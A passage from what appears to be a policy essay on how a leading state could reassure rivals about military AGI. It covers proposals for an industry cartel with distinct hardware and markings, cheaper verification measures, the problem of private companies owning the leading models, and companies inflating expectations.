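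Rendall and colleagues suggest that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to markets. Agreed markings would help inspectors identify systems that governments declared, but a government planning to cheat would leave the markings off. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might help monitor agreements and let states make binding commitments. That help would come late, since a rival needs reassurance before the leading state has AGI.

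Several of the other measures don't need such intrusive inspections, because anyone can read an act of Congress and a host government knows whether it has the chips. These measures cannot prove that trampling is impossible, but a rival with real doubts may not need proof. The United States could begin with them while researchers work on ways to check the models.

The last objection is that companies, not the government, own the leading AI. Patell and Guest reply that the government can buy what it needs, and that in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. They add that the companies and the government may grow closer, and that foreign governments may think this has already happened. These claims became more plausible in 2026, when Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models and set up a Super Intelligence Force. Company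 ownership is still a practical obstacle, because a rule about sovereignty would have to be built into models that private engineers train.

Companies also influence how frightened rivals become. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He doubts that the US government could do much to calm expectations, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to raise them. In September 2026 the government also raised expectations by renaming the whole technology "super intelligence".
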